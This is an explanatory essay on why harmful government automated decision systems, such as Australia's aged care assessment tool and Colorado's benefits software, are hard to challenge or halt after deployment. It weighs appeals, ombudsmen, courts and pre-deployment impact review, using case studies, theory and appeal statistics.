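# Why harmful government AI systems are hard to review, challenge or halt once in use

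## What it means to review, challenge or halt a government AI system

Governments use software to set benefits, flag suspected fraud, direct police patrols and screen families for child-protection visits. An automated decision system is software, from fixed rules to machine learning, that makes an official decision or materially shapes one. The term is deliberately broad because a simple scoring formula can cut someone's care just as a neural network can, but it still needs limits. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a proposal from the New York research group AI Now Institute, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) warn that too broad a definition would require an agency to assess its spell-checker, while one that is too narrow would miss the systems that allocate school places.

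A system is deployed when it begins to affect real cases, including in a live pilot. Contesting a result means disputing the decision, or the system behind it, with someone who can change it.

### One cut in home care

Mrs Doyle, an invented example, is 81, lives alone and has 30 hours of publicly funded home care a week. A nurse visits for the yearly reassessment and types her answers into a form. A formula converts the answers into a care level, and she learns by letter that her care will drop to 19 hours a week from next month. Her health has not improved. The nurse thinks the result is wrong but has no authority to change it.

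At this point, Mrs Doyle could want to get her own hours back, to have somebody find out whether the formula scores other people wrongly too, or to make the agency stop using it. People who talk about "challenging an algorithm" tend to treat these aims as one, although most of the routes open to her serve only one of them.

Her cheapest option is an internal appeal, in which the agency reviews its own decision. This can restore her hours, depending on what the reviewer is allowed to change. If the reviewer can only check whether the nurse entered the right answers, and the answers were right, a bad formula will produce 19 hours again.

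Australia has had a close parallel since November 2025. An assessor records an older person's health and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm uses the record to set a funding level for home support. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) lists these classification decisions as automated. In guidance for 1 November 2025, officials told assessors not to use the override function to move a person between levels of ongoing home support. The guidance appears in the department's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026).

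People can still ask for a review, and many have. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132; applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. Liao does not account for the remaining 65. Reviewers therefore changed about 59 per cent of the 224 decisions they either affirmed or changed. This is not the tool's error rate, because people with strong grounds are more likely to ask for a review. Review clearly helps some people, but a successful request does not change the formula. It is also slow. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) says internal review can take up to 90 days, and describes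 families who don't ask for one because they fear being put on an even lower level.

If the appeal fails, Mrs Doyle may go to a tribunal or an administrative hearing, where someone hears evidence and can replace the result. In the United States, Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for much home care. Under its rules, set out in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the agency must generally keep up her services until the decision if she asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect. But there are exceptions that could affect a challenge to a formula. The agency may go ahead with the cut before the decision if the hearing shows that the sole issue is one of law or policy, provided it promptly tells her so in writing. Under another rule in the eCFR, it need not grant a hearing at all if the sole issue is a law requiring an automatic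 change for some or all beneficiaries. Whether the nurse misrecorded how well Mrs Doyle climbs stairs is a question of fact, but a complaint that the formula gives too little weight to dementia looks more like a dispute over policy, and an agency could argue that it falls outside the hearing.

A court can go further. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was the best one. Mrs Doyle may therefore lose if the agency followed a valid rule, even though 19 hours is far too few. But if the agency had no legal authority for the formula, or gave her no usable reasons, a judge may be able to strike down the rule or forbid its use, which would benefit everyone the formula scored. Courts' powers differ from country to country. Going to court usually takes a lawyer, money and a lot of time, as home-care recipients in some US states have found.

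An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about public administration, costs her nothing and can look beyond her own case, though how far depends on the inquiry. When Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman took up the aged care tool in April 2026, critics objected, as HelloCare reported, that the office was examining complaints but not the algorithm. The October report was tougher than they had feared. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how inputs produce results. But the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct, or how often people received a wrong one. The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision where the result is clinically inappropriate.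 The department only "noted" this proposal and cited a more limited procedure for escalating difficult cases.

The same office reached a firmer conclusion about a whole system in August 2025, when it found that automated cancellations of unemployment benefits were unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework*. The responsible department accepted the recommendations addressed to it in a second report that December, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). The department was free to reject them, because an ombudsman can only make recommendations.

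The remaining routes for challenge are the press and elected representatives. In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Australia's aged care minister in Parliament whether the reforms were just "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Twenty-one federal politicians signed an open letter, and an opposition senator introduced a bill to restore human override. On 3 June the government made a concession for one group, announcing a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, whose rapid decline the tool had repeatedly failed to register. In November a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). By then the tool had been setting funding levels for a year, and assessors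 still had no authority to correct it.

| Route | Correct one decision | Examine the system | Stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeal | Yes, within the rules that bind the reviewer | No | No |
| Tribunal or hearing | Yes | Only as far as the single case requires | Rarely |
| Judicial review | Yes, often by sending it back to the agency | Its lawfulness, seldom its quality | Yes, where the court finds it unlawful |
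| Ombudsman | By recommendation | Yes, within the scope of the inquiry | By recommendation |
| Press | Occasionally, through embarrassment | Yes, as far as sources and records allow | Only by pressure |
| Elected representatives | Occasionally, by taking up a case | Yes, sometimes with power to demand documents | Yes, by changing the law |

Withdrawal, in the last column, means an authority's decision, voluntary or forced, to stop developing or using a system. The options in the table that Mrs Doyle can use cheaply and on her own address only her own case, while any that address the formula need a lawyer or someone else's decision to act.

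### Who answers for the result

Suppose Mrs Doyle asks who decided. A vendor wrote the formula, an agency bought it and gave its output legal force, the nurse (the frontline official here) supplied the answers, and Mrs Doyle supplied the facts. Each holds part of what she would need to prove the result wrong.

The vendor knows how the formula works and may call that knowledge a trade secret. Reisman and colleagues accept that some parts of a system have commercial value, but doubt that its existence, its purpose or the results of the agency's own assessment do. They want agencies to sign contracts only with vendors that waive secrecy over testing and performance. That assumes the agency is buying the system. The data company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. After reporters exposed the arrangement, the mayor's office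 let the contract lapse.

Reisman and colleagues write that government agencies themselves struggle to assess how their own systems are used and whether those systems harm some groups more than others.

Frontline officials can be blamed for algorithmic decisions they have no power to change. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* recalls the argument of Michael Lipsky, an American policy researcher, in his 1980 study *Street-Level Bureaucracy* that teachers, nurses and social workers exercise discretion because rules are always incomplete and every client differs. Without discretion, an assessor who sees that the rules have missed something can do nothing about it. When journalists pressed the Australian department about poor results, a spokesperson replied that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice" first, as quoted in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames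 humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. But the department had forbidden assessors to change the result the algorithm produced from that advice. Many assessors do not work for the department. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* records A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts to organisations that carry out the assessments.

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) places responsibility on the public institutions that design and implement such tools. That principle seems right, and from it Mrs Doyle knows whom to name in her complaint, but she still lacks the evidence, which remains spread along the chain.

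### Four kinds of examination

The institutions that build, buy or supervise a system can examine it without waiting for a complaint. They can assess it before use, monitor it during use, audit it against a standard, or evaluate its effects on people afterwards. The terms for these activities are muddled, and the most useful attempt to clarify them is still *Examining the Black Box*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, produced with the charity DataKind UK in April 2020. A slightly condensed version of its table of tools is below.

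| Tool | When | Who by | Example | Status in April 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | After deployment | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | "Gender Shades" study of facial analysis | More established, limited scope |
| Regulatory inspection | After deployment, potentially ongoing | Regulators, auditing and compliance professionals | UK data protection regulator's draft audit framework | Emerging |
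| Algorithmic risk assessment | Before deployment, potentially ongoing | Creators or commissioners of the system | Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | Established in other fields, new to algorithms |
| Algorithmic impact evaluation | After deployment | Researchers, policymakers | Stanford study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Established method, new to algorithms |

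The last column is a snapshot of 2020, but the division by timing holds up well.

Pre-deployment review is any examination of a system that must be finished before the system may affect real cases. One structured, documented form of it sets out a system's expected effects and safeguards. The institute called this algorithmic risk assessment, but it is now usually called algorithmic impact assessment. The assessor, listed in the "who by" column, is normally the body that wants the system.

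The institute treats monitoring as a continuation of other tools, so it has no row of its own. It should be considered separately because a system that was lawful on its first day can later become unlawful. The Ombudsman's report on benefit cancellations was subtitled "When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't", and the International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA* notice draws the lesson that all agencies should keep testing automated systems against law and policy while they run.

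"Audit" can mean either a bias audit or a regulatory inspection. A bias audit tests one hypothesis by comparing a system's inputs with its outputs. In "Gender Shades", researchers ran labelled photographs through three companies' products and found that they misclassified darker-skinned women most often. In a repeat test a year later, error rates for that group were 17.7 to 30.4 per cent lower. Outsiders could run these tests because the products accepted anyone's photographs, whereas only an assessor can enter data into Mrs Doyle's formula. A regulatory inspection is broader. It covers code, records, staff and the organisation around the software, so it needs the agency's cooperation or a legal power to compel it. Such powers typically belong to an oversight body, an institution with a duty to check government, such as an auditor, ombudsman, data protection authority, inspector general or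 legislative committee.

Evaluation means finding out what happened to people. The Stanford researchers compared child-welfare screening in Allegheny County before and after the county introduced a risk score, which they could do only once the score was in use. They found moderately better accuracy in the cases that staff chose to investigate, slightly worse accuracy in those they turned away, and no large or consistent differences by race. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that other reviews of the tool conflict with one another.

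Impact investigation applies to all of these. It uses evidence from the people and records concerned to find out who a system affects, how, and how badly. An agency can begin before deployment, using old case files, trials and consultation, though nobody will have experienced the results yet.

### Two claims, and the gap between them

One claim in this field is that government AI systems are hard to challenge after deployment, because the people a system harms and the bodies meant to supervise it struggle to learn of it, prove the harm and have it stopped. Another is that systems therefore need review and impact investigation before deployment. Reisman and colleagues argue for early review because an agency can still negotiate before it signs a contract, and the public and elected officials can still push back before anyone is harmed.

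The case for reviewing a system before use needs more than evidence that it is hard to challenge later. The same secrecy, thin expertise and institutional self-interest could make early review equally ineffective, and some harms may appear only in use. It might also be cheaper to improve the later routes, for instance by letting Mrs Doyle's nurse override the system. Delay also harms people when a system would have treated them more consistently than the officials it replaces, as the Australian department says its tool does. However, even if appeals were quick and easy, prior review could be worth having, because a successful appeal cannot undo three months without enough care.

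Early scrutiny of Australia's tool missed the question that later mattered. In 2023 the department ran a three-month trial, collected 22,002 assessments and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The consultants mainly judged whether the data could support a classification system working alongside funding assessments. They wrote that it was out of scope to judge whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The department later removed the human's discretion anyway. It cited 22,000 live trials to the Ombudsman, although Liao reports that a Senate hearing had established that the algorithm never went through a trial before rollout. Both claims can be true, because the trial covered the questions and supplied data for the algorithm. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman answered that the trials concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier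 legislation.

In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute found a lack of evidence that risk assessments work as a means of governing algorithms, and no published case study of Canada's version in practice. Whether that has changed is an empirical question, and the evidence on both claims comes in several forms with different weaknesses:

- Theories of timing explain why an early decision might be easier to change than a late one. They cannot say how much easier.
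- Surveys and experiments can isolate what makes individuals contest a decision or let it go, though what people say they would do about an imagined refusal may not match what they do about a real one.
- Court cases expose a system's workings in detail, and show what a successful challenge took. They over-represent people who found a lawyer.
- Public inquiries can obtain internal records that no claimant would see. Governments tend to set them up after the worst failures, so they say little about ordinary ones.
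- Audits and algorithm registers give breadth. A register is a public list of the automated systems a government uses; the US federal version is the inventory, which marks as "high-impact" any AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Both depend on what agencies disclose.
- Collections of withdrawn systems show who stopped them and at what stage, but not how many harmful systems are still running.
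- Records of completed pre-deployment reviews bear most directly on the case for early review. The test is whether a review changed or blocked a system, which a completed form alone cannot establish.

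## Theories of why the timing of review matters

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the timing problem its best-known form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can avoid a technology's harm only if they know about it while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge thought this seldom happened. Early on, they can change almost anything but know too little about the effects to justify a change. Later they know the effects, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could have predicted its effect on the air.

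Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless. His answer to the dilemma was to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people would discover a mistake quickly and could fix it at little expense. For a benefits agency, that would mean a short contract, a manual process that still works and an official who can overrule the software, all of which make late review more effective. The dilemma therefore supports letting Mrs Doyle's nurse change the result as much as it supports an early impact assessment.

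Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on this without some prediction of its effects. He also doubts that people usually know so little in advance. The effects of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car in 1908. Government decision software is closer to the electric car, because US agencies have used computers to help decide cases since the 1970s, and their long record of failures can help reviewers foresee some problems, though not all.

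### How an agency gets locked in

Collingridge called the process that makes a technology hard to change "entrenchment", and economists call it lock-in. In a government agency it usually starts with staff cuts. The law professor Danielle Citron reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that Florida cut the workforce of its children and families department by 43 per cent after automating public benefits, and that Texas expected its system to let it cut 60 per cent of eligibility workers within two years.

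Next, the office loses the knowledge it needs to work without the computer. The remaining officials enter data and have little reason to learn rules that the computer applies for them. Nobody updates the paper forms and manuals. After a few years, going back to the old procedure means hiring people and training them in work that no one in the office has done recently.

The contract also makes a system harder to fix once it is in use. The vendor often owns the code, so the agency can't simply hand it to someone else to repair, and there may be few other companies to turn to. By 2007, 38 US states had hired contractors to build and oversee their Medicaid computer systems, and 20 of those had hired the same company, EDS.

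A system also becomes harder to stop once a finance ministry has deducted the expected savings from the agency's budget for next year, because the agency would have to find the money elsewhere. Collingridge described a similar circle in energy planning, where planners expected demand to grow and built more supply, and consumers confirmed the forecast by adjusting to that supply. Staffing can work the same way when an agency predicts that it will need fewer caseworkers, dismisses some, and then can't manage without the software.

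Finally, the reputations of the minister who announced the system and the senior officials who approved it become tied to it. Genus and Stirling note Collingridge's view that people with a stake in an entrenched technology can avoid criticism when scrutiny is light or the reviewers aren't independent. He also thought that experts commissioned by governments and large organisations tended to be too optimistic.

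Colorado's benefits system shows several of these problems together. The state launched it in September 2004 after a pilot of only 20 days in a few counties. One of its rules denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that had no basis in law. A newspaper reported the problem in May 2005, but programmers did not correct it until March 2007. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds.

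Texas also had trouble with its system, but in 2007 the software was running in only two counties. That March the state ended its contract with the consortium that had designed it and delayed the wider rollout. This is what Collingridge would have predicted, but the comparison proves little on its own, because the two states differed in other ways and federal regulators had reprimanded Texas for pressing ahead. Some lock-in is also harmless, as when an agency can't easily give up a system that works well.

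### Harms that never become disputes

Lock-in would matter less if harm came to light quickly. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, offer an explanation of why it often doesn't. They divide the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps:

- **Naming:** a person recognises that an experience has harmed them.
- **Blaming:** the person holds someone else at fault and believes that something could be done about it.
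- **Claiming:** the person tells whoever they hold responsible and asks for a remedy.

A dispute begins when the other side rejects all or part of a claim. Delay counts as a rejection if the claimant takes it as resistance.

Felstiner and colleagues give the example of asbestosis. Shipyard workers used to take trouble breathing for granted after ten years of installing insulation. The disease became grounds for compensation only when they began to see their breathlessness as a problem. According to Felstiner and colleagues, only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and most drop out at the early steps. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, a response in the same journal, points out that this is hard to measure because many injuries that nobody perceives cannot enter a researcher's data.

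The theory is about disputes in general and predates most automated government, so applying it to government AI is an inference. But Citron's cases suggest that automation can weaken each step.

Florida's online benefits application is an example of a failure at naming. In 2005 its menu had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such applications. A grandmother who couldn't find the right box received no refusal, and could easily have concluded that she wasn't eligible. Human clerks make this kind of mistake too, but she could have asked a clerk about it.

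To blame someone for a decision, people need some idea of what went wrong. Colorado's benefits system could give people no explanation beyond "Eligibility Denied", and it sent one family 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. Citron imagines a 60-year-old woman there who loses her apartment, spends two weeks with her sister and then sleeps on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which could entitle her to more food stamps, but the system doesn't classify her that way. The caseworker may have misrecorded the stay with her sister, or a programmer may have wrongly excluded everyone who stays with relatives. The result might also have depended on whether she was a "beggar", a question that the real software included for caseworkers although no federal or state policy required it. The system kept no record of how it reached each result, so the caseworker couldn't have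 told her which of these was the cause.

At the claiming step, a person on food stamps would meet a hearing officer who may assume that the computer is right. Citron cites studies in which people relied on automated decisions even when they suspected a malfunction. An expert who could explain the code might persuade the officer otherwise, but few people on food stamps can afford one.

Automation can also make decisions easier to challenge. Caseworkers make different mistakes from one another, while one wrong line of code affects thousands of people in the same way, so a lawyer who finds it may be able to represent them all. Colorado's errors were so numerous that they led to audits, press coverage and a class action. Citron suspects that a less spectacular failure would have stayed hidden. This seems likely, since a system that wrongly refuses one applicant in two hundred may never attract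 such attention.

The theory also gives a reason to doubt that improving appeals would be enough. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that reforms such as free legal help and small claims courts could widen inequality, because they help people who have already turned an injury into a dispute. A faster appeal would not help a home-care client who reads the letter about her hours and assumes the decision is final. Review before deployment could help her without anyone having to complain, but only if the reviewer considers cases like hers.

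### When programmers make policy

Citron's main argument is based on the distinction in American administrative law between deciding a person's case and making general rules. An agency owes a person notice and a chance to be heard when it decides their case, but when it makes a rule for many people, it must usually publish its proposal, invite comments and respond to them. The Supreme Court established this distinction in two cases. In 1908 it held that property owners were entitled to a hearing over a special tax based on their particular circumstances. In 1915 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule covers more than a few people, they can't all have a direct say in it. Public participation in rulemaking later replaced the individual hearing for such rules.

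An automated system can end up making rules as well as applying them, because programmers often change a policy when they translate it into code. For example, US food stamp law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of support, subject to six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The system would then apply the shortened rule to everybody, even though legislators had never voted for it and the public had never seen it. In Colorado, programmers coded more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007.

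Citron argues that a coding error can count as a policy even if the agency never meant to adopt it, because courts look at what an agency does. She cites a federal appeals court which found that an agency had adopted a rule in practice because it had followed its own policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. A benefits system may apply a distorted rule in hundreds of thousands of cases. She concedes that a change that only interprets an existing rule would arguably be exempt from public comment, and that closed code makes it hard to tell whether a change is of this kind.

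If Citron is right, agencies already have a duty to expose these rules to scrutiny before they bind anyone, and software has allowed agencies to avoid that duty. Prior review then looks much less like a new burden. But publishing the code wouldn't be enough. A systems analyst told Citron that even if Colorado had released its code, deciphering it would have taken a lot of time and money.

That expense also raises a problem in court. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, judges decide how much procedure a person is owed. They weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the government's interests, including cost. Suppose an expert would charge $200,000 to find a flaw that costs each claimant $2,000. The fee would be hard to justify in a single hearing. Across 10,000 claimants, the same work would save $20 million, and once programmers had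 corrected the code, later claimants would benefit at almost no extra cost. Citron argues that a court looking at one case will see the whole cost and a tiny part of the benefit. A class action could solve this problem as well as prior review could, but it needs a lawyer willing to pay the expert upfront.

### Rules in advance or lawsuits afterwards

The economics paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four conditions that determine whether a society should control a dangerous activity by regulating it in advance or by making people pay for the harm afterwards. The paper is about private parties, and its conditions do not fit government agencies well.

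Liability works well when those who create a risk understand it better than a regulator would, because the threat of damages then falls on the people best placed to prevent the harm. An agency ought to understand its own system better than an outsider does, but often the vendor holds much of the knowledge, and sometimes nobody has it. Citron cites a 2005 auditor's report that found that EDS, the vendor in Colorado, had done no risk assessment for legal compliance. A reviewer who can demand tests before launch can create knowledge that neither the agency nor the vendor has. Without that power, a reviewer is likely to know less than either of them, which favours liability.

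**Ability to pay.** A firm that would go bankrupt before paying for all the harm it caused has too little reason to be careful, which is an argument for regulating it in advance. Governments can almost always pay, which seems to favour liability, but the money comes from taxpayers, and the officials who chose the system may lose nothing. The payment may also go to someone other than the people harmed. An appeals board set Colorado's debt to the federal government at about $10.9 million for food stamps the state had improperly issued. Such a debt gives an agency a reason to avoid overpaying people, but it does not help applicants whom the system wrongly turned away.

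The chance that those responsible for harm will escape a lawsuit is a strong reason to act in advance. People who don't recognise an injury, or can't tell who caused it, don't sue. Public bodies may also have legal immunities that private companies lack.

**Administrative costs.** Lawsuits cost money only when someone is harmed and complains, whereas a universal review requirement imposes costs on every system, including harmless ones. This favours relying on lawsuits if harmful systems are rare. But one review can cover a system that will make hundreds of thousands of decisions, and litigating even a few of those decisions could cost more than the review.

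Under this framework, a government can review systems before use and still let people sue. The remaining question is whether the review is worth its cost when the other routes also exist.

### When review is worth its cost

A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Review pays if

p · q · L > C + (1 − p) · b · d

The left side is the expected harm that review averts, which is the chance that a system is harmful (p) times the chance that review catches a harmful system (q) times the loss averted when it does (L). The right side is the cost of the review itself (C) plus the expected loss from delay. That expected loss is the chance that the system is a good one (1 − p) times its monthly benefit (b) times the number of months of waiting (d).

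Suppose, using invented figures, that one system in ten is harmful and review catches half of those. A harmful system costs people $4 million a month and would run for 25 months before anyone stopped it, a loss of $100 million. The review costs $0.5 million and delays the launch by three months, and a good system is worth $1 million a month. The expected saving is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or $5 million, and the expected cost is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 × 3, or $3.2 million, so review is worth doing. This result is sensitive to the assumed figures, as the table shows.

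| What changes | Harm averted ($ million) | Cost of review and delay ($ million) | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Review catches only a fifth of harmful systems (q = 0.2) | 2.0 | 3.2 | No |
| Someone would stop the harm in 5 months (L = 20) | 1.0 | 3.2 | No |
| Review takes 6 months (d = 6) | 5.0 | 5.9 | No |
| One system in five is harmful (p = 0.2) | 10.0 | 2.9 | Yes |

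With the other figures unchanged, review breaks even when it catches 32 per cent of harmful systems, or when a harmful system would otherwise run for 16 months. Completed reviews provide evidence about the share of harmful systems caught, and the histories of withdrawn systems provide evidence about how long harmful systems run.

Averages can overstate what review before launch saves, because the faults that are easiest to find before launch are probably also the easiest to find afterwards. Suppose half of harmful systems have glaring faults. Review catches 80 per cent of these, but without review someone would stop them after 5 months anyway. The other half have subtle faults and would run for 45 months without review, which catches only 20 per cent of them. On average, review still catches half of all harmful systems, and a harmful system still runs for 25 months without it. Yet the expected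 saving falls from $5 million to $2.6 million, and review now costs more than it saves. To justify the delay, reviewers should therefore spend most of their time looking for harms that nobody is likely to complain about.

The model omits two effects that change the value of review. An agency that expects a review may test its system more carefully or drop a bad idea, which raises that value. A reviewer may also wrongly block a good system, which lowers it. The model also treats a dollar of care that Mrs Doyle loses as equal to a dollar the agency saves, which is hard to defend.

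### Harms that nobody foresaw

Review can catch a harm in advance only if someone thinks to look for it. Christian Sandvig, a researcher at the University of Michigan, gave this as a reason for his scepticism about algorithmic impact assessments when he spoke to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he divided the harms of algorithms into those that people can foresee and those they can't, and said he was afraid that the second group was "quite large". He said that many scandals involved results that no one would have wanted. He accepted that an assessment might make developers think harder and build something different, but found it hard to imagine anyone foreseeing some of the results.

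This is a serious objection, and if he is right about the size of the second group, q is low and review may not be worthwhile. But some unintended results can be found before launch. No one in Colorado wanted to deny Medicaid to women with cancer, and a tester who ran a few such cases through the software and compared the results with the statute would have had a good chance of finding the error. Benefits systems are unusual because the law already specifies many of the right answers. No statute gives the correct score for systems that predict behaviour, such as those that score families for risk. It is also harder to predict how people will behave around a system, such as whether caseworkers will stop checking its results or families will be too frightened to appeal.

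The best reply to Sandvig is to stage the review. Lawyers and programmers can first compare the coded rules with the law. The agency can then run the system on old case files, and after that alongside its officials without letting it affect anyone. The last stage is to use the system on a small share of real cases. This is already deployment, so some harms will come to light only after people have suffered them, but staging limits how many people are harmed. In the model, a harmful system used on a tenth of cases for three months does $1.2 million of damage instead of $12 million. If the system is good, those three months of waiting cost $2.7 million instead of $3 million, because a tenth of the public already has the benefit.

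A limited release is useful only if the agency can still reverse it. The agency has to keep its caseworkers and its old procedure, sign a contract it can leave, and hold off spending the savings. Collingridge recommended these precautions. Croy's question of how much to pay for them remains, although results from the earlier stages make it easier to answer. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology affects, or how to give them influence over more powerful interests, and releasing a system in stages doesn't solve either problem. Before a limited release begins, someone has to decide whose experiences the agency will record and what result would make it stop.

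## Surveys and experiments on individuals who contest automated decisions

An agency that releases a system in stages will probably count complaints and appeals to decide whether to continue. This works only if people contest the wrong decisions they receive. To do that, they need to be told that software shaped the decision and given a reason specific enough to rebut. A family can contradict a finding that their mother "climbs stairs unaided", but they can't argue with "care level 4" alone. People also need evidence, time before the deadline, and usually help. The reviewer must be able and willing to reach a different result.

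Most of these needs predate software. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, drew a similar list from Australian administrative law. Good practice there is to warn people of a likely adverse decision and let them respond before it is made. Afterwards, an affected person can ask for a statement of reasons containing the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasoning. Lyons and colleagues doubt that an agency could easily write such a statement for a decision made by an opaque system. They also ask whether an algorithm that reviewed its own decision would repeat it.

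*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways people can fail even when they have most of what they need to contest a decision: they get no reason, they get a reason they can't check, they have evidence but nowhere to take it, their reviewer has no clear standards, or they win and nothing changes. The last happens, for example, when a credit bureau admits an error but doesn't correct the record.

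### How many people appeal, and how many win

Britain publishes unusually complete figures for Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for people with long-term illness or disability. Case managers decide these claims, so the figures are only indirect evidence about automated decisions, but they show how people respond when the state refuses them money. A claimant must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. The table, from DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), covers post-assessment decisions made in England and Wales from January 2021 to December 2025. An award review re-examines the claim of someone who already receives the benefit.

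| | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Claimant asked for reconsideration | 20% | 12% |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Completed reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals that DWP conceded before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Decisions the tribunal overturned, of those it heard | 65% | 80% |
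| Decisions appealed, of all decisions | 7% | 4% |
| Decisions the tribunal overturned, of all decisions | 3% | 1% |

The tribunal sided with the claimant in about two-thirds of the appeals it heard against initial decisions, but it heard very few. At least half of all completed reconsiderations of initial decisions ended with the same award and no appeal. Some of those claimants may have accepted that DWP was right, and others may have been too ill or tired to go on, but the figures don't show how many were in each group. Waiting may also have put some people off. The median reconsideration of a new claim took 43 days in April 2026, down from 79 days three months earlier.

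The 3 per cent figure is a share of all initial claims, including those that led to an award, and most people who received an award had less reason to complain. DWP refused about 1.7 million of the 3.6 million initial claims. The tribunal overturned roughly 110,000 decisions, equal to about 6 or 7 per cent of the number of refusals, although some of those appeals concerned the size of an award. More appeals against the later decisions are still to come.

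Appeals can leave most wrong decisions in place even when their success rate is high, though officials sometimes cite a high rate as a sign that appeals work. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 wrong decisions, people appeal against 10 per cent of them, and 70 per cent of those appeals succeed. Reviewers correct 700 decisions and the other 9,300 stand. A low appeal rate limits the number of corrections, however good the reviewers are.

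| Wrong decisions appealed | Appeals that succeed | Corrected | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 700 | 9,300 |
| 10% | 100% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 5% | 90% | 450 | 9,550 |
| 40% | 70% | 2,800 | 7,200 |

In the third row, the success rate has risen to 90 per cent, but fewer people get what they are owed. This could happen if an agency made appealing harder, so that only people with very strong cases persisted.

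As with the reviews of Australia's aged care tool, the success rate of appeals doesn't show how many decisions were wrong. Seven hundred successful appeals could come from 1,000 errors or from 100,000. To find out, an agency would have to redecide a random sample of the cases that nobody appealed. This is more worthwhile when decisions are automated, because a single faulty rule may cause thousands of errors.

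### Why people give up

In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied how poor people challenge decisions about land and housing. Near Chennai, in India, they spoke to 20 land deed applicants from the Irula, a historically marginalised Indigenous group, along with three staff of a local charity and six officials. Around Boston, they interviewed six people seeking housing assistance, two case managers, three lawyers and four housing authority staff. Neither place used an algorithm for these decisions. The researchers chose them to learn what people already struggle with, because governments are developing algorithmic tools for housing.

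In the Indian villages, following up an application meant losing a day's income to travel to a government office, where officials might claim the application had never arrived. Women said that "unlike people who have studied, we can't speak well or courageously". Residents of one village believed a local leader had moved them down the housing list because they hadn't supported him in an election. They were still willing to contest decisions, but preferred to do it together, for example with a letter from several families.

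In Boston, applicants generally had ten days to answer the housing authority's letters, and some people would not appeal at all. One woman, an immigrant from El Salvador, was reluctant because she didn't want to "stir up trouble", but she did appeal against the authority's refusal to give her family priority, and won. Asked later about the refusal, she said, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." Her case manager had understood the reason and guided her through the appeal.

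She won without understanding the decision, because she had a helper who did. This counts against the view that people mainly lack a good explanation, but one case can't show how often help makes the difference. Karusala and colleagues also found many of their participants through charities, lawyers and case managers, so people who gave up alone are probably under-represented.

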